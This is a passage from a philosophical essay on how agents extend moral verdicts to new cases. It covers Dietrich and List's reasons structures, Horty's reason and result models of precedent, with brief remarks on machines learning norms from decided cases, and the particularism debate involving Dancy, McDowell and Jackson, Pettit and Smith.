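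With this fourth verdict, the semi-courageous and courageous extensions coincide, because the agent has now learned verdicts both in ordinary times and in an emergency. They cover the same 147 ordinary contexts, along with every emergency that offers at least one of the six life-saving acts and at least one of the three acts of type C. That adds (2⁶ − 1) × (2³ − 1) = 63 × 7 = 441 contexts, for a total of 588.

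### The widest version

With only the original three verdicts, none of these methods covers a menu with acts of all three types, because the agent has seen only two types at a time. Each method in effect copies a learned verdict to a context that offers the same sets of properties, or the same sets of relevant properties.

In a footnote, Dietrich and List describe a wider version that derives the verdict from the weighing relation instead. It keeps the courageous requirement about context properties, but the new context no longer has to offer the same sets of relevant properties as a learned one. It is enough for one available set to weakly outweigh every available set, including itself.

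When acts of all three types are available, {saves a life} outweighs both other sets, so only acts of type A are permissible. There are 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 such menus. Another 147 menus have acts of exactly two types, and 3 × 7 = 21 have acts of only one, which accounts for all 511 menus. Each menu can come up in ordinary times or in an emergency, so the widest version covers the entire target domain of 1,022 contexts.

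| Extension | What must match a learned context | Arithmetic | Contexts covered, including the three learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | All properties on offer | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 |
| Semi-courageous | All context properties; the sets of relevant properties on offer | 3 × 7 × 7 | 147 |
| Courageous | Causally relevant context properties; the sets of relevant properties on offer | 2 × 3 × 7 × 7 | 294 |
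| Widest | Causally relevant context properties | 2 × 511 | 1,022 |

The ranking of a, b and c covered at most 14 contexts. As with a ranking of the three types, the wider coverage depends on assuming that neither the hour nor an emergency matters.

The widest version can still fail to give a verdict when an act has a new combination of properties. Suppose a tenth act breaks a promise and saves nobody, and the only alternative is c. The agent has never compared {breaks a promise} with the empty set, so its weighing relation may not rank one against the other. If it doesn't, the formula for permissible options permits neither act. Dietrich and List also consider a more lenient rule, which permits an option unless another strictly outweighs it, and so would permit both. Neither result is a sensible response to the agent's ignorance, and the widest version avoids both by giving no verdict unless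 one of the available sets weakly outweighs all of them.

An agent could fill the gap by assuming that the weighing relation is *separable*, meaning that adding the same property to both sides of a comparison never changes the result. The agent has learned that {saves a life} outweighs {saves a life, breaks a promise}. If the relation is separable and ranks the two remaining sets at all, the agent can remove "saves a life" from both sides and conclude that the empty set outweighs {breaks a promise}. Dietrich and List call theories with a separable weighing relation *atomistic* and all others *holistic*. Atomistic theories are more useful for new combinations of properties, but particularists deny that reasons behave this way.

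### When the extended verdicts are accurate

An extension is *accurate* if it gives the true verdict in every context it covers. Dietrich and List prove a theorem that gives a sufficient condition for each of their three methods, and the conditions become increasingly strong:

- The cautious extension is accurate if some reasons structure explains the true verdicts in the whole target domain.
- The semi-courageous extension is accurate if a structure that explains the true verdicts is an extension of the agent's own. It must have the same weighing relation and make the same properties relevant in every learned context.
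- The courageous extension is accurate if, in addition, that larger structure has the same causally relevant context properties as the agent's own.

The condition for the cautious extension is weak because it does not require the agent to have the right reasons. Suppose a new context offers exactly the same sets of properties as a learned one. Then the two contexts have the same context properties, so whatever really matters in one also matters in the other. Each option in the new context has a counterpart in the learned one with the same relevant properties, so the true verdicts on the two must agree. The agent has learned the true verdict on the counterpart and can repeat it for the new option without knowing what explains it.

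So the agent needs a suitable list of admissible properties for the cautious extension, but not a theory of reasons. The method is close to universalisability, but it replaces the vague phrase "relevantly similar" with a definite list. If the nurse's list is good enough, she can treat a second employer like the first, even if she is mistaken about why employers should not know.

The semi-courageous extension, by contrast, requires the agent's own theory to be right. In the nine-act example, it adds 120 contexts to the cautious extension, all of which include a night-time act. If night rescues really are worse because they endanger the rescuers, no structure that explains the true verdicts extends the agent's structure. The courageous extension adds 147 emergencies, and the fourth verdict about a, b and c shows how its condition could fail.

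The condition for the courageous extension is also sufficient for the widest version, although Dietrich and List do not state a theorem about that version. The condition requires the true verdicts to follow from the agent's entire weighing relation, so once the agent has the right relevant properties for a new context, the relation gives the right verdict, whether or not the menu resembles a learned one. But to rely on this, the agent must trust every comparison in the relation, including any that no learned verdict has tested.

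The theorem gives no grounds for believing that any of its conditions holds. Dietrich and List think that a large and representative set of observed contexts can do so, but that a small one gives only weak evidence. By that standard, three daytime choices in ordinary times are a poor basis for 1,022 verdicts.

### From choices to moral verdicts

The accuracy theorem is about a person's choices. In their 2017 paper, Dietrich and List apply their framework to rightness, but without the predictors. Using the theorem to judge new moral cases therefore transfers their result from choices to rightness.

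The theorem still holds when it is applied to a moral theory instead of a person's choices. The 2016 paper assumes that a person always chooses something, while a moral theory may leave no permissible option, but the proof does not use that assumption. However, "causally relevant" has a different meaning in a moral theory. Dietrich and List's Weak-willed William forgets his manners when he smells chocolate, so the chocolate causes a change in what he cares about. In a moral theory, an emergency might make a promise matter less whether or not anyone's attitude to promises changed.

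The bigger difference is in what counts as a true verdict. A prediction about a choice is accurate if the person makes that choice, which an observer can later check. A moral extension has to be judged against something else, and the two obvious candidates are the correct verdicts and the verdicts that some person or institution endorses.

If the nurse wants to match what her hospital endorses, she can test her theory's predictions by working out a verdict on a case she has not discussed with anyone and then asking the ethics committee. If she wants the correct verdict, she cannot simply observe it. The committee's answer and her own considered judgment are both evidence, but both could be wrong, so she has to support the theorem's conditions with moral argument as well as a record of successful predictions.

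Dietrich and List planned to take up moral learning themselves, and in a November 2017 workshop talk they announced a part on learning to be moral, for humans or robots. List's project page *Reasons, rationality, and choice*, last modified in June 2018, includes the 2016 and 2017 papers together but no separate paper on that subject.

List had already presented the framework to people interested in moral machines at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in May 2016. The philosophical challenge there was to express moral theories in a form that a machine could apply. In *Engineering Moral Machines*, Fisher, List and colleagues report on several candidate forms, including logics of obligation, the optimisation methods of decision theory, and reasons structures. They also ask whether a machine needs to know only how to act, or also why.

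The three extensions suggest that a machine that meets only learned contexts can manage with a list of verdicts, and that the cautious extension requires only a list of admissible properties as well. Beyond the cautious extension, the verdicts depend on what the machine treats as a reason. Two machines could agree on every learned case but treat the same night-time rescue differently because only one counts the hour as relevant.

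### Schwarz's criticism

In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz does not object to most of this framework. He regards it as a version of multi-attribute utility theory, a standard method in applied decision analysis that evaluates options by their combinations of attributes. Dietrich and List add that the attributes that count can vary with context. But Schwarz doubts that the properties their model selects are the agent's reasons.

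Suppose you prefer a cup of coffee to a cup of peppermint tea because you like the taste of coffee. The coffee is in a red cup and the tea is in a blue one. A structure that considers only the colour of the cup, and ranks red above blue, predicts your preference correctly, even though colour is not part of your reason. Schwarz complains that Dietrich and List give no informative account of what makes taste, rather than colour, the selected property.

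Dietrich and List offer some criteria for choosing between structures that fit the same choices. They suggest counting a property as relevant only if it makes an observable difference to what the person chooses. For example, if you still take the coffee after we swap the cups, the colour of the cup was not what mattered. We could also ask you what mattered, or prefer the structure with fewer relevant properties.

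Their formal version of the swapping test compares choices between two options in contexts with the same context properties. The test is to find a case in which adding a property to a chosen option, or removing one from it, means the person no longer chooses it. This works only if the observed choices include the right comparisons. If you have only ever seen coffee in red cups and tea in blue ones, your choices cannot show whether you are choosing by the drink or by the color of the cup. The nurse has the same problem, because in her lessons nobody without the patient's consent had a health interest in the diagnosis. She can imagine a case that separates the two factors, but then she needs a verdict on it.

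Schwarz suggests that Dietrich and List could define a property as selected if and only if it is a reason for the agent's preference. This would exclude the colour of the cup. But he points out that they could not then use selected properties to explain what reasons are, because the definition already relies on the idea of a reason.

This is a serious objection to reducing reasons to something more basic, but a weaker objection to the account of new verdicts. The nurse can start with a hypothesis about her reasons and use the structure to work out what it implies about the landlord or the brother, without first defining what a reason is, though she has to get the hypothesis from somewhere else.

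Schwarz also doubts the role of attention. In their work on choice, Dietrich and List suggest that people attend to different properties in different situations, and that this explains some apparently irrational behaviour. But if the selected properties are reasons by definition, it is unclear what attention has to do with them. The moral version avoids this problem, because what matters morally in a context does not depend on what the agent notices.

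Schwarz's remaining objection does apply to the moral version. Suppose you carry an umbrella because it is raining. The rain is a good reason to carry it, but you ultimately care about staying warm and dry. Schwarz concludes that a "reason" can be either something that ultimately matters, such as staying dry, or a fact, such as the rain, that suggests an option will promote what matters. He thinks Dietrich and List model only the first kind.

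Dietrich and List's treatment of uncertainty offers a partial answer. They allow an option to have different outcomes in different states of the world. In their example, a flood barrier costs 100 whether or not there is a flood. Having no barrier costs nothing if the river stays low and 1,000 if it floods. Suppose that what matters is expected welfare, and that a forecast raises the probability of a flood from 5 to 20 per cent. The expected cost of having no barrier rises from 50 to 200, so building one becomes the better option. The forecast changes the verdict, although what matters and how it matters stay the same.

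So the framework can accommodate the effect of the forecast, or of the rain, but Schwarz is right that neither appears in it as a reason. The fact that the patient's illness is hereditary is a reason to tell his brother in the same way that rain is a reason to carry an umbrella, though protecting the brother's health may be what ultimately matters. Even with the right reasons structure, the nurse would also need to know that the illness was hereditary to reach the right verdict about the brother's call.

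## The view that new cases are settled by comparison with decided ones

Some philosophers and legal theorists think that people can reach moral verdicts on new cases directly from decided ones, without a complete theory. Judges in common-law countries such as England and the United States work this way. They look for earlier decisions that resemble the dispute in front of them, follow the ones that are close enough, and explain why the others do not apply. An agent who relies on a theory of reasons has to commit herself on what matters in situations that nobody has judged yet, but these judges rarely go that far.

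The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* gives two reasons to doubt that anyone will ever have a complete moral theory to apply. First, a moral theory must be tested against people's considered judgments, so they may reject it because of what it implies about a particular case. Second, any theory that captures the complexity of morality will contain conflicting considerations, and its priority rules are unlikely to resolve every conflict.

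### Casuistry and analogy

*Casuistry* is the method of resolving moral problems by comparing them with clear cases. Catholic confessors practised it widely in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and it fell into disrepute after Blaise Pascal attacked its laxity. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived it in the 1980s, after both had worked with a US commission on the ethics of research on human subjects. The commissioners held very different religious and philosophical views, but they often agreed on which kinds of research were acceptable. They disagreed much more about why. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that people can be surer of their verdicts on clear cases than of any principle that explains them, and that moral reasoning should start from those cases and use them to judge the doubtful ones.

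The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives a similar account of analogy in law. Two judges who disagree about why free speech matters may still agree that a new case resembles an old one and should be decided the same way. Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement". He accepts that some principle has to connect the two cases, but thinks it need not cover much beyond them.

People reason like this outside courts and commissions too. Kumar and May call it "consistency reasoning" in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*. They give the example of someone who thinks it wrong to support cruelty to dogs and cats. Pigs seem no less intelligent than dogs and no less able to feel pain, so it seems wrong to support cruelty to pigs as well.

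Kumar and May also cite experiments on two dilemmas. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a large person off a footbridge to their death. Most people approve of pulling the lever and disapprove of pushing. But participants who had already condemned the push were more likely to condemn pulling the lever. Psychologists often describe this as an irrational effect of the order of the questions, while Kumar and May think the participants were probably treating like cases alike.

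They may well be right about the participants. Still, someone who began by approving of pulling the lever could conclude just as consistently that pushing is permissible. Comparison can show that two verdicts conflict, but not which one to give up.

### Two models of precedent

The philosopher John Horty has developed two models that specify exactly when a decided case settles a new one. Mullins (2026) sets out both in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*. In both models, a case has two possible outcomes and consists of a set of *factors*. A factor is a fact that always favours the same one of the two outcomes.

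On the *result model*, only the facts and the outcome of the earlier case matter. A new case must go the same way if it is at least as strong for the winning side, which means that it meets two conditions:

- It contains every factor that favoured the winning side in the earlier case.
- It contains no factor for the losing side that was absent from the earlier case.

On the *reason model*, the court also records a reason for its decision, consisting of one or more of the factors on the winning side. Write X for the set of factors in the case and R for the reason. Let V be any set of factors for the winning side, and U any set for the losing side. The decision gives V priority over U, written U < V, whenever

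R ⊆ V and U ⊆ X.

The reason, alone or together with other factors on its side, outranks every set of opposing factors present in the case.

A collection of decisions is inconsistent if it implies both U < V and V < U for some pair of sets. A court may decide a new case for either side, on a stated reason, as long as the decision would not make the collection inconsistent. These priorities serve the same function as the weighing relation in a reasons structure, but they come from individual decisions and cover only the comparisons made in them.

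### A promise and sixteen combinations

Suppose that two factors favour breaking a promise:

- f₁: a life is at risk.
- f₂: the promisee, the person who received the promise, would not mind.

Two others favour keeping it:

- g₁: the promise was solemn.
- g₂: the promisee is relying on it.

Each factor can be present or absent, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations. The agent has decided one of them, in which f₁, f₂ and g₁ were present and she broke the promise because a life was at risk. The table shows which combinations this precedent binds, meaning that she must break the promise there too.

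| | Neither g₁ nor g₂ | g₁ only | g₂ only | g₁ and g₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither f₁ nor f₂** | – | – | – | – |
| **f₂ only** | – | – | – | – |
| **f₁ only** | with the reason | with the reason | – | – |
| **f₁ and f₂** | by the bare result | by the bare result (the precedent) | – | – |

The bare result binds two combinations of factors, counting the precedent itself. A new case must contain both f₁ and f₂ to be at least as strong for breaking, and it must not contain g₂. Once the agent adds her reason, the precedent binds four combinations, because a new case no longer has to contain f₂.

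In the case of f₁ with g₁, a life is at risk and the promise was solemn. The result model leaves this case open, because the reasons for breaking the promise are weaker than in the precedent, where the agent could also point out that the promisee would not mind. The reason model settles it, because the only factor that favours keeping the promise is g₁. To keep the promise, the agent would have to rank g₁ above f₁, but she has already ranked f₁ above g₁.

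If the new case also includes g₂, the promisee's reliance on the promise, the agent may still break the promise because a life is at risk. She may not keep it merely because it was solemn, but she may keep it for a reason that includes the promisee's reliance, because the precedent doesn't settle how f₁ compares with g₂. Lawyers call this *distinguishing* a precedent, which means deciding the new case for a reason that includes something absent from the old one.

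Even the count of four overstates how useful the precedent is. In two of those combinations nothing favours keeping the promise, so the agent hardly needs a precedent to break it. Only nine of the 16 combinations have at least one factor on each side. The bare result settles one of these nine, the precedent itself, and the reason settles one more.

### How the priorities accumulate

Further decisions settle more combinations. Suppose the agent now faces the open case of f₁ with g₁ and g₂, and breaks the promise because a life is at risk. She has ranked f₁ above both opposing factors together, so she must break the promise in all eight combinations that include f₁. In a later case, nobody's life is at risk and the promisee would not mind, but the promise was solemn and the promisee is relying on it. The agent keeps the promise because of the reliance, which binds her to keep it in four more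 combinations. After three decisions, she has settled eight of the nine combinations with factors on both sides. Only f₂ with g₁ is left, where the promise was solemn but the promisee would not mind.

The agent could have decided the second case the other way, keeping the promise because the promisee was relying on it, and been just as consistent with her first decision. She would then have had to keep any promise that the promisee relied on, even with a life at risk, unless f₂ was present as well. Most people would find this much harder to accept, but the reason model gives no basis for preferring either history.

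Consistency is also a weak test because it allows priorities to run in a circle. Four decisions, each in a case with one factor on either side, could establish that a life at risk outranks solemnity, reliance outranks a life at risk, the promisee's indifference outranks reliance, and solemnity outranks indifference. These decisions are consistent by the definition because no two of them reverse each other.

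Progress is also slower when there are more possible factors. Suppose there are p possible factors on the winning side, r of which make up the reason, and the precedent contains q opposing factors. The precedent then binds 2^(p − r) × 2^q combinations, or 2 × 2 = 4 for the promise. With ten possible factors on each side, a precedent decided for a single reason against three opposing factors binds 2⁹ × 2³ = 4,096 combinations, about 0.4 per cent of the 1,048,576 possible. Each factor that the agent adds to her reason halves the number of combinations bound.

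### From parents to machines

Families also build up priorities like this. In an example from Horty (2025), two parents, Jo and Jack, have agreed to respect each other's decisions about their children. Emma, who is nine, has done her chores and homework but has not finished her dinner. Jo lets her stay up to watch television because she is nine. The next night Max, who is twelve, asks for the same thing. He has not finished his dinner either, and he has also not done his homework. Jack may refuse because of the homework, which was not an issue in Emma's case, but not because of the dinner, since Jo has already decided that being at least nine matters more than an unfinished dinner.

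In 2022 Ilaria Canavotto, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, and Horty proposed that machines could acquire norms in this way. *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (Canavotto, 2023) describes the resulting body of norms as "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances", and discusses a robot childminder as a possible application. Parents could decide cases as they came up, and their decisions would gradually limit what the robot could do in later ones, so nobody would have to write a full code of conduct in advance. According to *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023), Canavotto was developing the approach with Horty and the philosopher Eric Pacuit.

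The Vienna Science and Technology Fund's *Acquiring and explaining norms for AI systems* describes a project that Horty is running with Agata Ciabattoni and Cristinel Mateis until November 2028. They aim to translate large collections of norms, such as traffic regulations, into a form machines can use and to derive complex norms from simple decisions, as lawyers do from cases. Others have applied Horty's wider account of reasons and priorities to machines that learn by trial and error, as in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025).

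When several people contribute decisions, some are likely to conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example under the result model. Case 2 is stronger for the plaintiff than Case 1, which the plaintiff won, yet the court decides Case 2 for the defendant. Case 3 must then go to the plaintiff because of Case 1 and to the defendant because of Case 2. A robot whose owners had decided cases like this would need a way to choose between the conflicting decisions or to proceed without choosing. Canavotto published an article on reasoning with inconsistent precedents in 2025.

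### Whether similarity presupposes a rule

Any two cases are alike in countless ways and different in countless others. The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin argue that a judge cannot pick out the similarities that matter without a rule or principle that makes them matter. A judge who has such a rule can apply it directly to the new case, so the comparison adds nothing. Without one, she is making a fresh moral judgment, even if she calls it an analogy.

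This is a strong objection to vague appeals to similarity. The argument about dogs and pigs, for example, depends on the claim that intelligence and the capacity for pain matter and that being a pet does not. Someone who accepts that claim can apply it directly to pigs without comparing them to dogs.

A better reply comes from the reason model. The legal philosopher Grant Lamond, whose work Horty draws on, argues in *Do precedents create rules?* that precedents do not create rules. He holds that a court decides on the balance of reasons in the case before it, and that later courts must treat that decision as correct. In the promise example, the rule "break a promise whenever a life is at risk" would cover eight of the 16 combinations, but the agent's first decision bound only four. She had compared a life at risk with solemnity but had not yet considered reliance, so she had no general rule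 about lives and promises, and she did not need one to settle the case of f₁ with g₁.

Alexander and Sherwin could answer that the agent did have a rule, but a narrower one: break a promise when a life is at risk, unless the promisee is relying on it, in which case reconsider. Horty's own results partly support them. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, he proves that the reason model of precedent is equivalent to an apparently different model, in which courts lay down rules that later courts may narrow as long as the narrowed rules still give the right outcomes in the cases that relied on them. Horty prefers to think of courts as building up a shared priority ordering on reasons, but both models allow exactly the same decisions. The reply does establish that an agent can start without a general rule and settle its exceptions one at a time.

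The objection also applies to the list of factors. Someone has to decide that solemnity is on the list and the day of the week is not, and the precedents in the model do not determine that choice. The list plays the same role as the admissible properties in Dietrich and List's framework. Horty's models also require that every factor have a fixed direction and that adding a factor to the winning side never weaken that side. Reasons do not always combine this way. Heat and rain may each be a reason not to go running, yet rain on a hot day can make a run more pleasant.

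### Rereading an old decision

Mullins raises a difficulty drawn from how courts use precedent. Courts sometimes avoid following an earlier decision by pointing to a fact of the old case that is missing from the new one, rather than to something new. They treat that fact as necessary to the earlier outcome, even though the earlier court did not rely on it.

The agent could do this with her promise. Faced with f₁ and g₁, a case the reason model had settled, she could say that her first decision really depended on both a life being at risk and the promisee not minding. Her reason is now f₁ and f₂ together, so the precedent binds two combinations instead of four, the same two that the bare result binds. Mullins proves in general that if later courts may reinterpret reasons without limit, the reason model collapses into the result model, and the reason the earlier court gave makes no difference.

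Mullins treats this kind of reinterpretation as a limited form of overruling, which needs a different justification from distinguishing. He also explores constraints that would keep the two models distinct in practice. Economists have begun to study the same choices. In *A model of common law adjudication*, Panjwani (2025) extends a framework of reason-based choice to an appellate court that can follow, distinguish or overrule precedent, and uses it to explain "stealth overruling", in which a court abandons a precedent without saying so.

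Mullins's answer is sensible for courts, where written judgments and a hierarchy of judges let people notice and object when someone rewrites a reason. A person reasoning alone has less protection against this. If the agent did not write down why she broke the first promise, she may sincerely misremember, and a convenient memory would free her from a decision she now dislikes.

### The value of an open case

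The nurse can apply the reason model to her own lessons. Suppose her seniors refused to tell the patient's employer because doing so would break a confidence, even though the employer had money at stake. When the landlord phones, worried about the rent, he also has money at stake and nothing else in his favour, so the earlier decision binds her to refuse him. The brother's health is at stake, which was not true of the employer, so she may refuse him or tell him. If she tells him, her reason has to include his health.

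The agent's lessons fitted two rules, and the reason model does not select one over the other, which accurately reflects what she has learned. By contrast, the widest extension of a reasons structure gave verdicts even on emergencies, which the agent knew nothing about. An agent who works from precedents can tell when they don't justify a verdict, and can then ask for help. This is especially useful for a robot childminder, whose owners could tell it to call them whenever the precedents leave a case open.

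Leaving cases open also limits the damage from a mistake. An agent who adopts a false general rule will be wrong wherever the rule applies and something outweighs it. A bad precedent binds fewer cases, and anyone who meets a case with a new opposing factor is free to distinguish it from the precedent.

If the nurse tells the brother because his health is at stake, she sets a precedent of her own. When the cousin phones later, she no longer has to ask a colleague, provided that the cousin's health is at stake too and nothing new counts against telling him. But a cousin shares fewer genes with the patient than a brother does, so his risk is probably lower. A model in which each factor is either present or absent cannot represent that difference. Prakken, in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*, examines models with "dimensions", which can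 take a range of values, and proposes one that is less expressive than some alternatives but arguably easier to apply. He also studies the difference between a factor that is absent and one that is known to be false. This matters to the nurse because she may not know whether a caller's health is at stake, which is different from knowing that it is not.

The value of settled cases depends on what the agent wants from them. Horty justifies precedent partly by its value for social coordination. This justification suits a hospital or a family, whose members need to know what to expect from one another. If a nurse wants the verdicts that her hospital endorses, its past decisions are excellent evidence, and following them is part of her job. If she wants the correct verdict, a precedent supports it only to the extent that her seniors weighed the reasons correctly. A court may have to follow a precedent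 that it thinks is mistaken, but a person who becomes convinced that she was wrong to break a promise has no similar duty to keep breaking such promises.

Leaving a case open is a problem for the nurse, who has to do something while the brother is on the line. She can put him off until the patient wakes up, but that is also a choice, and it could harm him if he needs treatment soon. Her precedents limit the reasons she may give for telling him, but she has to judge for herself whether his health matters more than the patient's confidentiality.

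## The view that good judgment needs no theory

An experienced nurse might take the brother's call and know at once what to do. If a colleague asked which principle she was following, she might have no answer, or might name one and drop it as soon as someone mentioned an exception. Particularists think her verdict could still be perfectly good.

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* that the position in its boldest form is that there are no defensible moral principles. He suggests that the strongest defensible version is that some principles may be true, but rational moral judgment does not depend on having a suitable supply of them. Even if only this more cautious version is right, the nurse can be justified in a verdict about the brother without a reasons structure or even a precedent.

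### Reasons that change sides

The main argument for particularism starts from the *holism of reasons*, the claim that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. Dancy begins with reasons for belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But suppose you believe that a drug is making blue things look red to you and red things look blue. Then the fact that something looks red is a reason to believe that it is blue. It no longer supports "red" at all, so it is not just a weak reason for "red" that stronger reasons outweigh.

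Reasons for action seem to behave in the same way. The fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it for someone protesting a law that interferes in private life. Promising to do something is usually a reason to do it, but Dancy asks what follows if he has promised not to keep his next three promises. Wiping the sweat from a man's brow may be considerate, but that is no reason to do it if he is sweating from the effort of torturing someone. Dancy sees no grounds for thinking that moral reasons work differently from other reasons.

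Particularists distinguish reasons from the background that makes them reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the debate uses the example of a funny remark. An audience that will enjoy the remark *enables* its humour to be a reason for making it, and the remark's offensiveness may *defeat* that reason. Similarly, the fact that nobody forced you to make a promise is not itself a reason to keep it, but if somebody had forced you, the promise might give you no reason at all.

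In *Moral Particularism*, Brad Hooker (1999) finds the argument from belief unpersuasive. He suspects that your full reason for believing that something is red includes your belief that conditions are normal, and that this fuller reason always counts in favor of believing it is red.

Even if Dancy is right about every example, holism does not imply that an agent can do without a theory, because a reasons structure can make different properties relevant in different contexts. In the nine-acts example, breaking a promise counted against an act in ordinary times but not in an emergency, and a very small theory covered both cases. Particularists must therefore also claim either that no manageable theory could describe how context changes our reasons or that good judges do not need one.

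### What experience can teach

Dancy also argues from the way people learn. The philosopher W. D. Ross thought that we first see in one case that keeping a promise counts in favour of an act, and then see that it does in every case. He compared this to learning from pairs of matches and pairs of balls that two and two make four. Dancy asks what anyone could notice in the first case that would show how promises count in all the others.

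One answer is that a feature matters in a case if it would decide the issue wherever it was the only relevant feature. Dancy replies that every feature passes this test, even the colour of the brother's socks, which would settle the question if nothing else were relevant. He also finds it odd to measure a feature's contribution by imagining it alone. He compares this to assessing a footballer's part in a win by asking how the match would have gone with no other players on the field.

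Yet people do learn from moral experience. Dancy's example is an adolescent who sees the importance of tact in one situation and is then more tactful in others. He considers this a harder problem for particularists than the complaints that they are inconsistent or that they make morality like choosing chocolates. His explanation is that experience shows a judge what a feature *can* contribute. Having seen it matter in one case, she may think it might well matter in a new one and check whether it does, but she is not entitled to conclude that it must.

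Dancy compares this knowledge to knowing the word "and". Someone who knew only that "and" joins two statements would not understand "two and two make four", "the smoke rose higher and higher" or "And what do you think you are doing?" Competent speakers understand all of these, and Dancy doubts that they do so by comparing each with a central use.

The nurse's lessons have taught her that a patient's consent and a person's interest in his own health can each matter, so she knows to consider both when the brother calls. She might also imagine a simpler case, in which he is merely curious. Dancy allows that a judge may sometimes need to work from other cases, real or invented, to see the right answer. Nate Jackson's *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (2016) draws on the philosopher John Dewey's analysis of imagination to explain more fully how this works.

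But the nurse can use "it might well matter" only to decide where to look. Particularists usually explain how she reaches a verdict by appealing to something like perception or skill. The philosopher John McDowell describes the person who knows what to do as someone who "sees situations in a certain distinctive way". The comparison with seeing has limits, since the nurse has to judge an act she has not yet performed and may never perform. Benedict Smith, in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, warns that if observers simply see the moral character of each case, particularists risk returning to a crude empiricism in which isolated experiences justify beliefs by themselves.

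Comparing good judgment to a skill is more promising, because skilled people can often do something well without being able to explain fully how they do it. But the comparison leaves open what the skilled judge is responding to.

### Concepts that outsiders cannot follow

McDowell answers that she may be responding to something visible only from within a moral outlook. Moral differences always depend on other differences, but he points out that the acts a moral concept covers might still share nothing that anyone could identify without using the concept. Philosophers call this claim *shapelessness*.

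Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* collects the examples that make this view attractive. Margaret Little notes that it can be cruel to kick a dog, tease someone who is easily hurt or leave a friend off the guest list for a party, while causing pain with a spinal tap need not be. She thinks nobody can say what the cruel acts share without relying on the idea of cruelty. Simon Kirchin considers a child who badly wants some chocolate. Refusing to share it might be cruel, but it can be kind if the child's teeth are at risk, and sharing might still be kinder if someone has just hurt her feelings. He thinks such variations could continue indefinitely.

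Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, adds an example from Chinese culture. An elderly man puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents, and people who share the culture recognise an act of filial piety. An outsider might watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common and still not know why they count as pious. He would then be unable to recognise a pious act of another kind.

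If moral concepts are shapeless, no one could write the nurse a manual that covered every betrayal of confidence in non-moral terms. She could learn to recognise betrayals only by coming to care about what her colleagues care about. She could then apply the concept to calls that none of them had taken.

### The argument from patterns

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith think that shapelessness would make this last ability impossible. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), they begin with how our verdicts depend on descriptive facts. When we learn that someone broke a promise, we judge the act wrong. If we then learn that she had to break it to save a life, we judge it right. If we then learn that many more people died as a result, we judge it wrong again.

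Their argument against particularism has five steps:

1. Worlds that are identical in every descriptive respect are also morally identical. A complete description of a world therefore settles whether a given act in it is right.
2. So there is a set, possibly infinite, of complete descriptions on which an act is right.
3. People learn the word "right" from a finite number of examples and can then apply it to new acts.
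4. They could not do this if the descriptions in the set had nothing in common, or if what they had in common was impossible to detect.
5. So right acts share a descriptive pattern, in the weak sense of something that allows a learner to go from old examples to new ones.

A particularist might reply that there is a pattern, but that descriptive language cannot express it. Jackson, Pettit and Smith call this "false advertising", because they think it would turn the exciting new thesis that morality has no principles into G. E. Moore's old doctrine that moral properties are a kind of their own.

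Tsu attacks the fourth step with several rival accounts of how people learn concepts. The philosopher Jay Garfield argues that a pattern would have to be short and clear for people to learn it. But hardly anyone has produced a convincing pattern even for games, which Ludwig Wittgenstein thought were united only by overlapping similarities.

In his own reply, Dancy uses another account, from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* explains, people may learn "bird" by picking up features typical of birds, such as flying and having feathers. A penguin counts as a bird because it has enough of these features. Rosch's subjects took longer to identify penguins as birds than robins, which would be strange if they were checking both for the same common feature. Tsu also cites Horty's work on default reasoning. Someone who hears that Tweety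 is a bird will conclude that Tweety flies, then withdraw that conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin.

These accounts explain how people could learn a moral word even if its instances shared no single feature. But Jackson, Pettit and Smith define a pattern as whatever allows a learner to go on to new cases. If the nurse judges new cases by their resemblance to typical wrong acts, that resemblance is itself a pattern in their sense, and a descriptive one if the typical features are descriptive. The same is true of a set of defaults and their exceptions. The two replies therefore do less to undermine Jackson, Pettit and Smith's actual conclusion than Tsu supposes.

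Tsu has a better point about similarity. People call both jadeite and nephrite jade, though the two minerals have different chemical compositions. Whether they count as similar depends on the standard of comparison. All jade is either jadeite or nephrite, but Tsu regards this shared property as trivial, just as it would be trivial to say that all wrong acts are either thefts or killings or something else on a long list. He argues that the claim that moral words apply to similar things has little content until someone specifies which similarities count.

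### A pattern in the judges

The pattern might also lie in people's responses to the acts rather than in the acts themselves. Funny jokes may have nothing in common except that they amuse people like us. Jackson, Pettit and Smith call the moral version of this view "restricted particularism" and suspect that many self-described particularists really hold it.

They object that it misrepresents how people argue. We ask someone who defends abortion why she opposes infanticide, and someone who rejects contraception as unnatural why he wears glasses. These challenges concern similarities between the acts, not between people's reactions to them.

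López de Sa (2008), in *Defending “Restricted Particularism” from Jackson, Pettit & Smith*, accepts that people argue like this but thinks a restricted particularist can explain it. He is inclined to agree that the argument from patterns defeats full particularism. To defend the restricted form, he uses David Lewis's theory that something is good if and only if we are disposed to value it under suitably reflective conditions, where "we" means the speaker and people relevantly like the speaker. He holds that people in a moral discussion presuppose that they are relevantly alike, which lets them treat similarities between acts as relevant to one another's verdicts.

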